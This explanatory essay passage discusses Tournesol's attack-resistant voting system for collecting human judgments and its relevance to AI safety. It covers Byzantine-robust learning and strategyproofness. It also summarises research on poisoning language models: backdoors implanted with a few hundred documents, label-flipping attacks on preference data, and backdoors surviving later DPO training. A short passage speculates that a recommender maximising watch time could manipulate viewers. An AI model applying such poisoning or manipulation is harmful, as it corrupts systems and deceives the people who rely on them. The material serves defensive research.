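The developers state that they have no proof for the complete system, and that finding one without sacrificing accuracy is a task for future research. Such a proof would cover cases that no simulation has tried. The theorem about Mehestan doesn't cover the complete system, because Tournesol changed the algorithm and because the theorem takes voting rights as given, whereas on Tournesol they depend on vouches and on who else rates the video.

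## Whether AI systems need preference data secured in this way

In the 2021 white paper, Hoang and colleagues, Faucon among them, argued that large AI systems could not be safe until somebody had built a secure collection of human judgments. Their argument has four steps:

1. Recommenders, chatbots and moderation systems learn from data, so whoever supplies the data shapes their behaviour.
2. Much of the data comes from the open web, where anyone with a motive can plant misleading material. An algorithm "trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted".
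3. Robust learning algorithms protect against a dishonest minority. They fail against a majority, and they have provable limits when honest people disagree.
4. Safe systems therefore need safe data, and ethical systems need secure data about what people think is right. In 2021 no such dataset existed, so no learning algorithm could be safe.

Even if poisoned data can corrupt any system, a secure collection of human judgments may not be the first priority, because a developer might gain more safety by cleaning the web text that a model learns from.

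### From faulty computers to dishonest voters

The idea of a Byzantine participant comes from computer engineering. In 1978 Robert Shostak, who was working on a NASA-sponsored project at SRI International, asked how many computers are needed to reach agreement when some send contradictory messages. He and Marshall Pease showed that tolerating n faulty computers requires at least 3n + 1 computers in total. Leslie Lamport turned the problem into a story about generals who surround a city while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. The three published it in 1982 as the Byzantine generals problem.

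*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues at EPFL, applied the idea to AI training. Developers often train a model on many machines. Each machine uses some of the data to propose a change to the model, called a gradient, and a central server averages the proposals. A single bad machine can control the result, just as one extreme vote can shift an average score. Blanchard and colleagues proved that every weighted average has this weakness. Their alternative, Krum, selects the proposal closest to its nearest neighbours. To tolerate ten bad machines, it needs at least 23 in total, and the proposals from the other machines must be reasonably accurate. Research on this approach continues. For example, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) deals with a variant called MultiKrum.

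Krum's guarantee assumes that all honest machines draw their data from the same source, so that their proposals cluster around one right answer. Voters are different, because two honest people can disagree about whether a video deserves an audience, and an attacker can pass for one more person with an unusual opinion. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, calculated what this costs. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than

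F / (N − F) × (largest disagreement between two honest users)

where the error is the distance between the collective result and the average of the honest users' preferences. With 10 malicious users out of 100, this is a ninth of the largest disagreement. With a third of users malicious, it is half. If all honest users agree, the formula gives zero.

In the same paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that false data can be just as harmful as false gradients. Critics had called Byzantine research unrealistic because it assumes an attacker can send the server any gradient, while in practice trustworthy machines often compute the gradients. The researchers proved that if a converging series of false gradients can steer the shared model to a target, some false dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes.

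They tested this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. An effective attack needed only 2,000 poisoned examples against 60,000 honest ones. When the researchers capped how strongly each user could influence the shared model, a gradient attack with the same goal failed.

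The proof covers only convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a false optimum, and systems that learn each user's preferences correctly from enough data. Deep neural networks generally don't meet these conditions. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory essentially applies when developers adjust only a network's last layer.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, nevertheless extend the reasoning to the largest models. They calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, no method can guarantee a squared error below about a million. Spread evenly over the parameters, however, that error would shift each one by only 0.001, when a typical parameter is about 1. The theorem does not show how much such a shift would change the model's behaviour. El-Mhamdi and colleagues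 recommend certifying the people who supply data and building secure public datasets of human judgments, citing Tournesol as an example. Their paper does not independently support the white paper, because Hoang and El-Mhamdi co-wrote both.

### One voter, one unit force

Tournesol's limit on influence comes from a fairness principle that El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) call "one voter, one vote with a unit force" in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. In an average, voters pull the result harder the further their preference is from it, so they can gain influence by exaggerating. Under the unit-force principle, everyone pulls equally hard at any distance, as in the regularized median.

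Tournesol's first algorithm, Licchavi, applied this principle. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, named it after a clan in ancient India with an early form of democracy. Tournesol's version found everyone's scores at once by minimising

misfit with the comparisons + λ · sum of [weight × |own score − collective score|] + λν · sum of (collective score)²

The first term keeps each contributor's scores in line with their comparisons. The second pulls each contributor's score for a video and the collective score towards each other, with a force that doesn't grow with the distance between them. The third pulls collective scores towards zero.

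Tournesol set both λ and ν to 1. With these values, one person with full weight can move a collective score by up to 0.5 if contributors' own scores stay fixed. The limit in the current system is 0.1, although the two scales aren't exactly comparable. Licchavi did not correct for harsh and generous raters, but Mehestan later added this correction.

Limiting each voter's influence doesn't make voters honest. A voting system is strategyproof if voters can never gain by misreporting what they think. Suppose two people give a video 0 and a third wants it to score 3. If the system takes the average, an honest vote of 3 produces a score of 1, while a vote of 9 produces the desired 3. Under the median, the third person gains nothing by lying. Byzantine resilience deals with a minority who might do anything, whereas strategyproofness also matters for ordinary users who exaggerate a little. If most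 of them do, the database fills with false preferences without any organised attack.

Strategyproofness, which means that no voter can gain by lying, is hard to achieve when a vote covers many items at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues studied the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all votes. A minority of colluding voters can't move it wherever they like. But in a simple example, voting honestly leaves a voter about 15% further from their goal than lying would, and other arrangements of votes can make this difference arbitrarily large. The largest gains require very particular preferences, so they are probably rare.

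Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that users of Licchavi can sometimes gain by being dishonest. Honesty is their best strategy if they provide enough data and the problem splits into separate questions, one for each score. Tournesol's problem doesn't split in this way, because every comparison involves two videos. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem "does not quite apply to our setting" and expected only "a reasonable amount" of strategyproofness. The present system also lacks a proof that covers all its steps.

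Farhadkhani and colleagues also tried Licchavi on a small language model with five million parameters. They adjusted its last layer using tweets that 100 users had posted during the 2016 US election campaign, and measured how often the next word was among the model's top three guesses. Licchavi improved the model about as much as a standard method. The test included no attackers, so it is evidence only that the limit on influence reduced accuracy only slightly.

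### Poisoning experiments on language models

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then adjust it using human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, as *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes it, people choose between answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically uses the Bradley-Terry model, as Tournesol does. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

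Pretraining is easier to poison than researchers had assumed when they supposed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents did similar damage to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). This held even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. The experiments tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on a narrower dataset.

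These results support the white paper's warning about uncontrolled data. But Tournesol's defences wouldn't have stopped the attack, because they apply to judgments from known accounts, while pretraining text comes from all over the web.

A secure set of judgments might still help if later training on it could remove the damage. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a small model, Qwen-3B, which was trained on poisoned reasoning examples and then given DPO with 10,000 clean samples of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack became less effective but still succeeded more than half the time, and the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. The paper concludes that removing such behaviour takes specialised preference data. The test covered only one model and one kind of data, but it is a reason to doubt that trustworthy preferences can make up for untrustworthy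 text.

Attackers can also target the preference data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews two earlier studies. In RankPoison, a 2024 attack by Wang and colleagues, a malicious rater reverses selected preferences. The resulting model gave unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a certain word, but otherwise behaved much as before. In PoisonBench, a test of many models, even small amounts of poisoned preference data changed the models' behaviour, and slightly increasing the share of poisoned data could have a disproportionate effect.

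Some defences don't require knowing who the raters are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes calculating in advance how much damage each comparison could do if someone reversed it. The developer then discards the K most dangerous comparisons or gives the riskier ones less weight. The paper proves limits on how much attackers can distort training if they reverse at most K comparisons. Discarding works best when attackers have concentrated on the high-impact comparisons, but it also loses honest data. Reducing weights is a gentler compromise.

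This approach limits the harm that a given number of comparisons can do, whereas Tournesol limits the harm that one person can do. If one attacker can open a thousand accounts, the developer has no sound basis for choosing K. K is much easier to estimate when the raters are known and each can submit only a limited number of comparisons, and the developer may then not need anything like Tournesol's voting system.

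### Secure judgments can still be wrong

Tournesol's contributors probably don't represent the public, so its scores could misrepresent what the public prefers even if the voting were perfectly secure. Hoang and colleagues considered giving underrepresented groups extra voting rights, but this would depart from the principle of equal force. It could also give attackers a new way to manipulate the scores if people can claim to belong to a favoured group without proof.

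Contributors may also judge carelessly. Hoang and colleagues expected most of them to judge by a criterion's name without reading its description. They recorded response times and slider movements to find out which judgments were well considered. They hoped to learn people's "volitions", the preferences people would want to have on reflection, which is a more ambitious goal than training on clicks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that authentic users also produce hate speech and misinformation, so a system that copies genuine behaviour can still do harm.

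Limits on influence can also mute a small group that is right when most people are wrong. Farhadkhani and colleagues warn that robust algorithms may silence minorities by discarding outliers. Tournesol keeps unusual votes and gives them the same influence as others, which is fairer to minorities but doesn't help them prevail. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite COVID-19 in March 2020 as important news that got too little attention. An equal vote at that time might well have ranked it too low. Giving experts more weight, as the white paper suggests, would help in such cases, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert.

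Developers can avoid many of these problems by paying raters whose identities and work they have checked. They then don't need trusted email domains or vouching. Vetting doesn't rule out a bribed or hostile rater, the kind of attacker in RankPoison, so limiting each rater's influence still makes sense. This approach also faces a political objection, because a company that selects the raters decides whose values count. Hoang and colleagues wanted journalists, teachers and public health officials to have more say.

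Tournesol's methods are more relevant when a company learns from the feedback of anonymous users, whom it can't vet. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the hope of repairing AI models with such feedback "a very dangerous illusion", because some of the users may be fake.

### YouTube and the risk from advanced AI

When Tournesol launched in 2021, its relevance to AI risk depended partly on Hoang's forecast that YouTube's recommendation algorithm would quite likely reach general intelligence within about ten years. People were watching a billion hours of YouTube a day, about 70% of it through recommendations. A system that maximises watch time might learn to change its audience, for example by promoting polarising videos that make people want more of the same. If so, Tournesol was a direct attempt to align a potentially dangerous AI.

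Sceptics replied that a model trained to predict past data has little incentive to influence the future, though this is less reassuring if YouTube uses reinforcement learning. They also doubted that advertising could pay for a much larger model. They added that YouTube wasn't trying to build general intelligence, so a company that was would probably build it first. That last point has held up well, since today's most capable general-purpose systems grew out of language models.

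Tournesol's data could be useful even if the forecast was wrong. Researchers who want AI systems to learn human values need to test their methods on realistic data, including the mistakes and manipulation attempts found on a public platform.

Hoang and colleagues also hoped that the database would help to build ethical language models, but called this "a very open research challenge". Tournesol had 190,000 comparisons in 2024, far more than the 10,000 samples in the *Thought-Transfer* test, so size alone may not be the obstacle. But contributors judged which videos deserve an audience, while training a chatbot requires judgments about which answer is better.

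A developer who trained on the raw comparisons would lose most of the protection, because Tournesol limits each user's influence only when it computes collective scores. In ordinary preference training every comparison counts equally, so someone who submitted a thousand would have a thousand times the weight of someone who submitted one. To prevent this, the developer would have to train on the collective scores or apply similar limits during training.
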